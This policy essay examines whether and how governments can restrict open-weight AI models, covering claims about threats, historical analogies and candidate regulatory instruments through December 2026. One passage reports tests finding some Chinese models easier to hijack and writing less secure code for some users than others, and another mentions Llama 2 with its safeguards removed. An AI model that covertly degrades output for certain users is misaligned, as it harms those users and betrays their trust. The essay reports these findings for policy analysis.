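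Even if companies partly captured these laws, abolishing them might make things worse. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system. California's law still requires risk plans and incident reports. New York is preparing to enforce its own law, and the state's attorney general announced a special AI unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

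A national government can also weaken rules by overriding local ones. Carpenter and Moss cite federal regulators who exempted national banks from state mortgage laws in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy. Supporters of the order say that differing state laws would be especially hard on small companies. The concern is reasonable in general, but it is a weak objection to California's and New York's frontier laws, which use the same thresholds and largely spare small companies.

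For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. In 2024, these experts mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals. The table shows the number of interviews in which experts mentioned each of the most common channels of influence.

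| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, by steering officials towards some issues and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Control of information that officials need | 9 |
| Officials' respect for high-status companies and people | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The interviews record the opinions of a small group and don't show how often each channel changed a law. They also took place before most of the campaign spending described here. But the most common answer applies to both sides of the dispute over open weights. A company that persuades officials to think mainly about biological weapons, or about competition with China, has influenced the law before anyone drafts it.

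Rules that companies have weakened can become stricter again. Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025 without the proposed audit requirement. Rubio-Licht reports that Newsom's November 2026 proposal would introduce baseline safety standards and mandatory third-party oversight.

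## How accounts of threat have shaped regulation

Experts mentioned agenda-setting to Kevin Wei and colleagues more often than any other channel of influence, and a company can set officials' agenda by describing a threat. But some threats are real, and officials who wait for proof that a model can help cause a pandemic may act too late. They have to judge such claims on incomplete evidence, often from people who would profit from the rules they propose. Enough time has passed to check several claims about open software and open models.

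### Terrorists and open source

On 30 May 2002, less than nine months after the 11 September attacks, a Washington think tank called the Alexis de Tocqueville Institution issued a press release titled *Open Source software may offer target for terrorists* (2002). It warned that terrorists might find it easier to disrupt American computer networks if the federal government switched to open-source software.

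The paper it announced, *Opening the Open Source Debate* (2002), followed in June. According to *'Libertarian' group attacks open source* (Middleton, 2002), the paper argued that anyone planning to attack a federal agency could get an exact copy of the agency's code. This was true of open-source programs, but defenders could read the same code. Ross Anderson argued that year that under ideal conditions the benefits to attackers and defenders cancel out.

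Bradner (2002), in *Fighting terrorism with obscurity*, pointed out that most of the paper was about licences, and that the small part on security implied it was better to hide flaws than to fix them. The paper's main target was the GNU General Public License, which requires anyone who distributes a modified program to share the modified code too. Microsoft also opposed this licence. Galli (2002), in *White Paper Attacks GPL*, noted that the paper repeated many of Microsoft's arguments and that Microsoft partly funded the institution. Microsoft confirmed the funding but would not say whether it had commissioned the paper, according to *Did Microsoft pay for Open Source scare?*

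The funding gave people a reason to be suspicious, but it didn't make the claim false. Bradner's objection is stronger because it would apply whoever had paid.

LinuxSecurity reports that Microsoft was also lobbying the Pentagon against open source, in what one military source called a "barrage" of contacts. The Pentagon had meanwhile asked MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, how much open-source software the department used. MITRE's *Use of Free and Open-Source Software in the U.S. Department of Defense* (2003) found 115 programs and 251 examples of their use in a two-week email survey. MITRE concluded that banning them all would seriously damage the department's defences, because some of the programs protected military networks and staff could change them quickly during an attack without waiting for a supplier.

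MITRE did not count flaws in open and closed programs, so it could not say which were safer. But it did examine the downsides of the proposed remedy, which the institution's warning had left out. Olavsrud (2003) reported in *Defense Department Issues Open Source Policy* that in May 2003 the Defense Department decided to treat open-source and proprietary software equally. Microsoft now hosts the July 2026 letter that praises the security of open-source software.

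### GPT-2 and fake text

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full model for fear that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abusive posts. OpenAI had no examples of such misuse, and its *Better language models and their implications* (2019) supported the fear mainly with samples of the model's writing. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half the model's attempts were reasonable.

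The company called the decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure it was the right one, and expected that some researchers could build a similar model themselves. It wanted governments to monitor how AI spread and what effects it had, but it did not ask for a law against publishing such models. It also discussed artificial text when it testified in Congress that June.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but warned against hinting at dangers without backing them up. Others thought OpenAI was right to consider misuse before publishing, as *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued in The Gradient.

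OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, after seeing "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for a version half the size that was already public. Other researchers had shown that misuse was possible by fine-tuning GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda.

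The lack of misuse before November is weak evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had published the full model in February. But GPT-2 was not widely used for propaganda after the full release either. What people feared came closer to happening with later models. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert propaganda campaigns that used its products, though none seemed to have gained much of an audience from them.

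The warning was therefore right about what later language models would be able to do, but it overstated the harm GPT-2 itself would cause. A law based on it could have held back safety research. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, and a ban on publishing models that size or larger would have covered nearly every open model that researchers now use to study safety.

### Biological weapons and the 2023 executive order

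In June 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a classroom exercise in which students without scientific training asked chatbots about causing a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had named four possible viruses and outlined ways to obtain them. The exercise had no comparison group that tried the same task with only a search engine.

The next month Dario Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that Anthropic had spent six months studying the problem with biosecurity experts. He said that current models could supply some of the knowledge missing from textbooks and search engines, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that models would supply all of it in two to three years. Anthropic did not publish the data.

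Elizabeth Seger and colleagues cited evidence of this kind that September in their paper on when developers should withhold a model. In November a writer using the name 1a3orn checked the paper's biological citations for *Propaganda or Science*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, and concluded that none of them was good evidence for restricting open models. The best were Anthropic's statements, which outsiders could not check. Most of the others led back to the classroom exercise, so a reader could easily mistake the long list for many independent findings.

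The essay also criticised a newer experiment, in which people tried to plan how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus with the help of Llama 2, as Meta released it or with its safeguards removed. This experiment also had no group that used only a search engine. 1a3orn noted that the foundation Open Philanthropy had funded most of the weak papers, and accused it of paying for research that would reach the same conclusion whatever the facts were.

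Anjali Gopal, who had worked on the Llama experiment, replied that a search-engine group would have made it more rigorous. She accepted that the paper did not show that current open models made biological terrorism much more likely, but she stood by its main conclusion, which was about future models with more knowledge and fewer errors. Seger and colleagues were also writing about future models. The essay therefore weakened the evidence about the models of 2023 more than it weakened the forecast about later ones, which nobody could yet test.

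Claims about the threat from AI influenced President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, which required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Another clause gave the Commerce Department 270 days to study the risks and benefits of powerful models with "widely available" weights and recommend what to do, but did not restrict those models.

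Better experiments appeared during those months. The research organisation RAND had teams plan biological attacks on paper, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. It found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI ran a similar comparison with 100 people. Biology experts with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points out of 10 higher on accuracy than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

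In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, reported that it had found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions in the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, decide what level of risk would call for action, and be ready to act. This was a sensible response to a forecast that might prove right, and it did not delay any releases.

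Federal policy changed in 2025 because a new president held different views. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January, and his AI Action Plan endorsed open models in July. The evidence on biological risk had not become more reassuring. In May, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help amateurs make biological weapons.

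The three years in Amodei's forecast ended in July 2026, and it is still unclear whether he was right. Models now do better than specialists on some written tests, but the main laboratory trial was too small to show whether they help beginners do laboratory work.

### Washington and Kimi K3

American officials had tried to restrict Chinese open models before Kimi K3 existed. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), they considered four measures in 2025:

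- putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign companies
- issuing an official warning about the laboratories
- making American hosts of Chinese models liable for security breaches
- using rules on supply chains to exclude the models

Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all four. Malay Mail (2026) reported that in June 2026 the administration was still holding off on listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies flagged as security risks, to avoid worsening relations with Beijing.

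On 16 July, Moonshot announced K3, a model that was cheaper than the leading American ones and seemed nearly as good. By 20 July, Axios was reporting renewed momentum for a ban, partly because some of the officials who had opposed the earlier measures had left. Nobody outside Moonshot could inspect the weights yet. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that the company published them on 27 July.

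On 22 July the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable on a large scale and of using Nvidia servers in Thailand that contained chips Chinese companies may not buy. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he thought Moonshot had probably trained its models on those chips. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" when distillation amounted to theft. Both men distinguished such theft from open release, which the administration still supported.

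The next day, the British and American testing institutes reported that K3 was much worse at hacking than the best American models. So the best public evidence about K3's danger was fairly reassuring, and the case for acting against Moonshot rested mainly on theft and competition.

Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, argues that the proposed remedies do not fit the accusations, because Moonshot could have used fraudulent accounts and smuggled chips just as easily to build a closed model. Stout adds that an Entity List designation does not stop Americans from downloading a public file. For example, the United States put Zhipu on the list in January 2025, and Hugging Face could still use the company's GLM-5.2 eighteen months later.

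Twenty-five companies published a letter defending open weights on 24 July. The letter described distillation as a long-established research technique, according to Lichtenberg's *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (2026). A group representing nearly 200 start-ups said a ban on open models would be an "existential threat" to hundreds of companies. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports that Beijing promised reprisals if Washington penalised Chinese AI companies. The Republican senator Tom Cotton wrote to the Commerce Secretary urging prompt action.

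Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that it "seems certain" the administration would put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List to protect American models. This had not happened by mid-October, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. In November the Commerce Department added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, none of them a Chinese model developer. It listed them because of the risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*).

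The White House completed a framework for testing frontier models in August. Companies can volunteer closed models for government review before release, and the framework explicitly does not restrict open models once they are public, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

Congress has considered narrower limits. A House bill introduced on 1 October would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. A Senate defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models from ten named companies, or models substantially derived from those models. Zhou notes that such rules could also discourage private use, because a company that sells to the government might avoid Chinese models in all its products.

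### The same threat, opposite rules

Both sides used China's progress to support their positions. Cotton argued that prompt action would help America keep its lead at the frontier and spread its own AI more widely. The companies behind the letter argued that open American models were a foundation for the country's leadership, and that if the world was going to build on free models, those models should be American.

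K3's quality was therefore evidence of strong competition from China, but it didn't show which response would work better. To judge that, officials would need to know whether restrictions would slow Chinese developers and whether good American open models would win users back from them.

Another perceived threat is monopoly. On 19 July David Sacks wrote that the leading closed laboratories, which he called a duopoly in revenue from models, wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". His claim about revenue is easy to check, but the evidence about the laboratories' intentions is weaker. An unnamed source told Axios that the laboratories or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models, while Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban.

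Fear of an oligopoly seems to have influenced the August framework more than fear of Chinese models did. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Chinese commentators also used the monopoly argument. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted experts who attributed the talk of a ban to America's fear of losing its technological monopoly.

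### Early warnings and false ones

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, some critics thought it was following a familiar pattern. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus pointed out that Dario Amodei and others at Anthropic had also worked on GPT-2, and described their method as "scare, hype, release".

Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, objected more specifically that finding "thousands" of flaws did not show a new kind of ability in Mythos, because Anthropic had already credited an earlier model, Opus 4.6, with finding more than 500 serious ones. Mythos scored 83.1% on a well-known hacking test, and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. Newport thought it was hard to tell how much better Mythos was because Anthropic had kept it private.

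Later evidence supported much of Anthropic's warning. Epoch AI confirmed the jump in models' ability to exploit flaws but was less sure about their ability to find them, which Newport had questioned. Anthropic's June forecast of when other companies would catch up was, if anything, too cautious, since by August GLM-5.3 had come close to Mythos Preview at building attacks.

The harm is harder to assess than the capability. Nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by early October, but investigators may be unable to tell which model an attacker used. A legislator can accept that the capability is real without assuming that many attacks must follow.

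People whose prediction fails can always say it was early. This is more believable if they said in advance what a model would be able to do and roughly when, and later models moved in that direction. GPT-2's successors did become much better at writing convincing text. Later events have not supported the 2002 warning in the same way. Governments and companies adopted open-source software almost everywhere, and although it has had serious flaws, it has not proved generally less secure than closed software.

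### Questions for a legislator

1. **What will happen, and by when?** Amodei's 2023 forecast gave a period of two to three years, so people can now compare it with events. A warning without a date can stay alive indefinitely.
2. **Compared with what?** The classroom exercise showed what students could learn from a chatbot. To find out how much the chatbot added, the researchers also needed students who used only a search engine.
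3. **How many independent sources are there?** Staff can trace the citations back to the original experiments, as 1a3orn did. Ten papers that cite one experiment provide one piece of evidence.
4. **Who has checked the secret evidence?** Publishing details about biological weapons or unrepaired flaws can be dangerous. The claimant can still show them in confidence to a government institute or to experts it did not choose.
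5. **Would the rule prevent this particular harm?** If the complaint is that a company stole a model's abilities, stopping businesses from using the resulting model may reduce the thief's income, but it will not stop a terrorist from downloading it.
6. **What would the rule take away?** MITRE discovered that some of the software a ban would remove was protecting the Pentagon's networks.
7. **Who gains, and would the argument survive without them?** Microsoft had an interest in the 2002 claim, as Anthropic has in warnings about open models and Nvidia has in warnings about monopoly. A legislator can ask someone with no stake in the outcome to repeat the analysis.
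8. **What evidence would end the rule, or make it stricter?** A law can expire unless legislators renew it, or take effect only when independent tests find a specified ability. Without such a provision, a restriction based on a mistaken forecast may last for years, while a correct forecast may lead to no action until after the first disaster.

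## Whether restriction can work when strong models come from several countries

A government can have little power over an open-weight model even when it is right that the model is dangerous. Most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and an American or European law against publishing weights would not bind those companies. Once the weights are published, even the Chinese government cannot recall the copies.

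Governments have faced similar problems with encryption, nuclear weapons and research on bird flu. They had much more success restricting nuclear weapons than the other two.

### Ciphers, bombs and bird flu

In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition. Companies could sell it at home but needed a licence to export it, and they could easily get one only for weak versions with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, used about 250 computers to find such a key in three and a half hours.

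Foreign companies did not have to follow these rules. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The American government was also losing in court. Daniel Bernstein had sued it in 1995 because he needed an arms-export licence to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. Federal judges ruled that his source code was speech protected by the First Amendment. An appeals court agreed in May 1999, then withdrew its ruling to hear the case again. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed the rules. Companies could now export most consumer encryption after a single review, and anyone could publish encryption source code online if they notified the government.

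The controls had delayed strong encryption in ordinary products such as web browsers, which helped American spies but left the public less secure. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade encryption, because programmers had never removed it.

Nuclear secrets did not stay secret either. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few newly qualified physicists to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a workable design within about three years. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. The plants that make plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a bomb are expensive and hard to hide, and inspectors can keep count of the material. These controls have slowed some determined governments, such as North Korea's, without stopping them, but no terrorist group is known to have built a bomb.

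In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December a US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Officials could not find a practical and legal way to send those details only to the scientists and health agencies that needed them. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and approved both, though Fouchier's by only 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence, then granted it. Both papers were published by the end of June, so the restriction delayed them by about six months.

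The information became public in all three cases. Nuclear controls kept working because a bomb also needs a scarce material. Encryption needs only an ordinary computer, so governments had nothing left to control. The H5N1 papers fall in between, since repeating the experiments still required a suitable laboratory and considerable skill.

### What is still scarce in AI

Model weights are like encryption software in that anyone can copy them at almost no cost. But training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, and running the largest models well takes expensive servers. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) puts the cost of hardware to run the most capable models at full capacity at up to millions of dollars.

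Hardware for smaller models is becoming common. The Atlantic Council reports that more than thirty new laptops, with up to 128 gigabytes of memory, can run models of about 120 billion weights. Kimi K3 would need the memory of eleven such laptops. Restrictions that rely on scarce hardware therefore work best for the largest models and against attackers who want to run many copies. They will weaken as small models improve.

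R Street Institute's *Model Panic* suggests judging any restriction by whether it controls the capability itself or only who can easily get it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks after developers have lost control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints, which are stages that users or developers cannot easily avoid, such as buying chips.

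| Instrument | Does it bind a Chinese developer? | Does it affect a copy on a private machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on domestic use | No | Yes, but officials would rarely find out |
| American export controls on weights | No | No |
| Controls on chips | Indirectly, by limiting what it can train | No |
| Duties on hosting services | Only where it runs a service itself | No |
| Mandatory tests before release | Only if it wants to do business in the country, or China requires them too | No |
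| Liability | Only if a court can reach its money | Only if investigators identify the user |
| Safe harbour | Only if it wants the protection | No |

### Bans and export controls

A government could ban listed models by forbidding companies to use them or repositories such as Hugging Face to distribute them, or by refusing contracts to anyone who uses them. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) questions whether anyone could implement a ban at all.

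One difficulty with banning Chinese models would be identifying them, because people have made so many altered versions. Officials would have to decide how much retraining turns a Chinese model into an American one, and a company that buys software may not know which model it uses. Large companies with lawyers and auditors would probably still obey the ban, but criminals would ignore it.

A ban works much better when it protects the same people who have to obey it. For example, a government that fears a foreign model contains a backdoor can stop its own departments from using that model. This concern has some basis. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites tests that found Chinese models far easier to hijack than American ones, and reports that several write less secure code for some users than for others.

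In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, it exempted models whose weights were already public. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the Commerce Department's explanation that the benefits of publishing such weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so each more powerful open model would have narrowed the rule's scope. The Trump administration rescinded the rule two days before it would have taken effect.

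The June 2026 order against Fable 5 relied on older powers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the power to send a company a private licensing letter and a power over emerging technologies essential to national security. Neither is much use for restricting a model file that a company in Beijing has already put online.

The United States could try to control the weights of American open models instead. Developers would then have to check who each customer was, which would end open access and do little about misuse inside the country, as Just Security points out. Developers might also sue, as Bernstein did over cryptographic source code. His case is an uncertain guide, because the appeals court stressed that cryptographers read and write source code to exchange ideas, and nobody reads weights that way. Vagle (2026), in *A First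 Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing scheme include First Amendment protections.

### Controlling the hardware

Chips are the closest thing in AI to enriched uranium. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. Liang also said it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

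If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a country with a twentieth of its rival's computing power would reach that ability about 2.7 years later. But the best open models trail the best public closed ones by only months. Chinese companies may have closed some of the gap through distillation, smuggled chips and servers rented abroad. They may also use a larger share of their computing power for training, while American companies use much of theirs to serve customers.

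Chip controls have probably also encouraged open release. Webster notes that a company with few chips struggles to serve many customers while training its next model, and that publishing the weights lets other companies supply the servers. Cheung and Wang add that published weights let Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to the models directly. So the controls may have made Chinese models both weaker and more open. Export controls may still gain time but can no longer determine which country leads in AI, according to an article in Just Security.

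A law could require hosting services, the companies that run models for others, to identify large customers, watch for signs of misuse and suspend accounts, much as closed developers do now. Stout, who wants to abandon export controls that fail, thinks the companies that provide access to models are often best placed to act.

These duties would restore some safeguards to open-weight models without forbidding anyone to publish them. An attacker could still choose a host in a country without such rules, or buy the hardware. The duties would also reduce the privacy that attracts some honest customers. A hospital that rents servers to keep its records private, for example, may not want the host to read its prompts. A law could limit this problem by exempting small customers, but it would then miss some small-scale attacks.

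### Tests, lawsuits and safe harbours

Supporters of mandatory testing want the same rules for every model, wherever it comes from. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) prefers mandatory testing to a ban on Chinese models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but opposes exempting them from duties to reduce risk.

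A government can test some foreign models without a new law, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3 before its weights were released. But they could not have made its developer, Moonshot, delay the release if the results had been alarming. The United States could forbid hosting companies to offer an untested model, and Moonshot would lose customers, but the weights would still be on the internet. Mandatory testing therefore works well only when the developer's own government requires it. Exemptions for small developers would also leave some models untested.

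Liability would make someone pay for harm after it happens. In *Responsibility follows control*, the open-source developer Dries Buytaert compares AI to drink-driving. States set an alcohol limit, and many also let a victim sue a bar that served someone visibly drunk. Each rule applies to whoever controls the decision. For an open-weight model, the developer might answer for careless testing, the host for ignoring obvious misuse and the user for the crime itself. Buytaert would support blocking a release only in rare cases.

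A victim suing the developer would first have to show which model the attacker used, and investigators often cannot determine that. Liability also gives too little protection against catastrophes. If a company worth $5 billion publishes a model that causes $500 billion of damage, it can pay for only 1% of the damage. A Chinese company with no assets in the United States might pay American victims nothing.

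A safe harbour protects a company from certain legal claims if it follows set practices. For example, a developer that tested its model to an agreed standard could face less liability for later misuse. Developers would know what was legally expected of them, but once they had met the standard, they would have less reason to look for dangers it didn't cover.

Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose a different exchange in the Manhattan Institute's paper. The leading American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation and theft. In return, any laboratory that used this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each passed an independent risk evaluation. Gupta, Fuller and Speer think developers choose Chinese models largely because American open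 releases are unpredictable.

The proposal would give people an American alternative to Chinese models without stopping them from using the Chinese ones. Competition among hosts would keep the price close to the cost of computing. The proposal's success depends on what counts as "capable". If laboratories could satisfy the law with weak models, they would draw few users away from Chinese ones, but publishing their best models would add to the abilities available to attackers.

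### Where policy stands in December 2026

No US federal rule forbids publishing or downloading model weights. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reported that the White House adviser Michael Kratsios spoke against export controls on open-weight models in August 2025. The administration still supported open release after the ban debate of July 2026. Its August framework for government testing is voluntary and does not restrict open models that are already public.

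The newest American commitments are about how companies manage risk. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Meta and Nvidia publish weights, so the audits will cover some open-weight developers. The six companies do not include Amazon, which makes the strongest American open-weight model, or any Chinese company.

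Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is only a proposal for now, but because China belongs to the G20, it could in principle lead to common tests for Chinese and American models.

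China has gone further than either towards regulating the export of weights. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports and exempted technology that is already public. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) identifies the best models as a main target. The draft would ban some exports outright, such as the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, according to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

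Consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the ministry published it. On 22 October an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas (*China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026)). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, so the draft had not stopped Chinese companies from publishing their best models.

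The final rules could be stricter. At a roundtable that China's supreme court held in May, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three tiers. Developers would register basic open-source technology, put frontier technology through a security assessment, and in principle never publish technology central to national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, would forbid publishing any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, Huang's rule would have barred the publication of GLM-5.3. Cheung and Wang, who describe both proposals, think Beijing is moving towards tiers of this kind.

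Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will make the Chinese government stop open releases, because the government already watches the Chinese internet closely. It might stop them after a cyberattack that the world blamed on a Chinese model, or after proof that a model could help create a new disease. Chinese officials may also feel they can wait, since American labs with more advanced models will probably encounter new dangers first. This reasoning assumes that the danger will be visible in time and won't come from a model that has already been published.

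### What a delay buys and whom it costs

If restriction can only delay the spread of a capability, the delay lasts until a developer it does not bind can publish a model with that capability. Suppose a Chinese company could publish a model with a new hacking ability today, an American company in five months, and a French company in a year. An American law against publishing such a model would cause no delay. A Chinese law would delay the spread by five months, and a joint American and Chinese law would delay it by a year.

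Restricting American open models achieves little while Chinese companies are ahead, and China's cooperation would do more than any law Congress could pass. In September the two countries set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Delaying the spread of dangerous capabilities by a year would help more with hacking than with biology, because biological defences take longer to build.

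Other countries would bear much of the burden of restriction. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published one too. A Lawfare article treats Rio's model, and Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 the day after the June order, as responses to American policy. Nobody could have trained such models within a day or two of the order, but it gave Z.ai a good reason to advertise access that Washington could not cut off. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), the former US official Saif Khan expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin.

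Chatham House considers it much better for middle powers to rely on foreign open models than on foreign proprietary ones, though this is still a form of dependence. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that Europe would exchange one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese models uncritically. Users would still rely on Chinese companies for each new version.

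*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats China's draft controls as a possible turn away from open release. If China stopped publishing its best models, a health ministry that had built its services on Kimi K3.1 Pro would eventually have to choose between its ageing copy, a closed Chinese service and a closed American one. A joint American and Chinese restriction would leave it with the same choice. Countries in that position would have more reason to support a joint restriction if their hospitals and power companies got vetted access to the withheld models.
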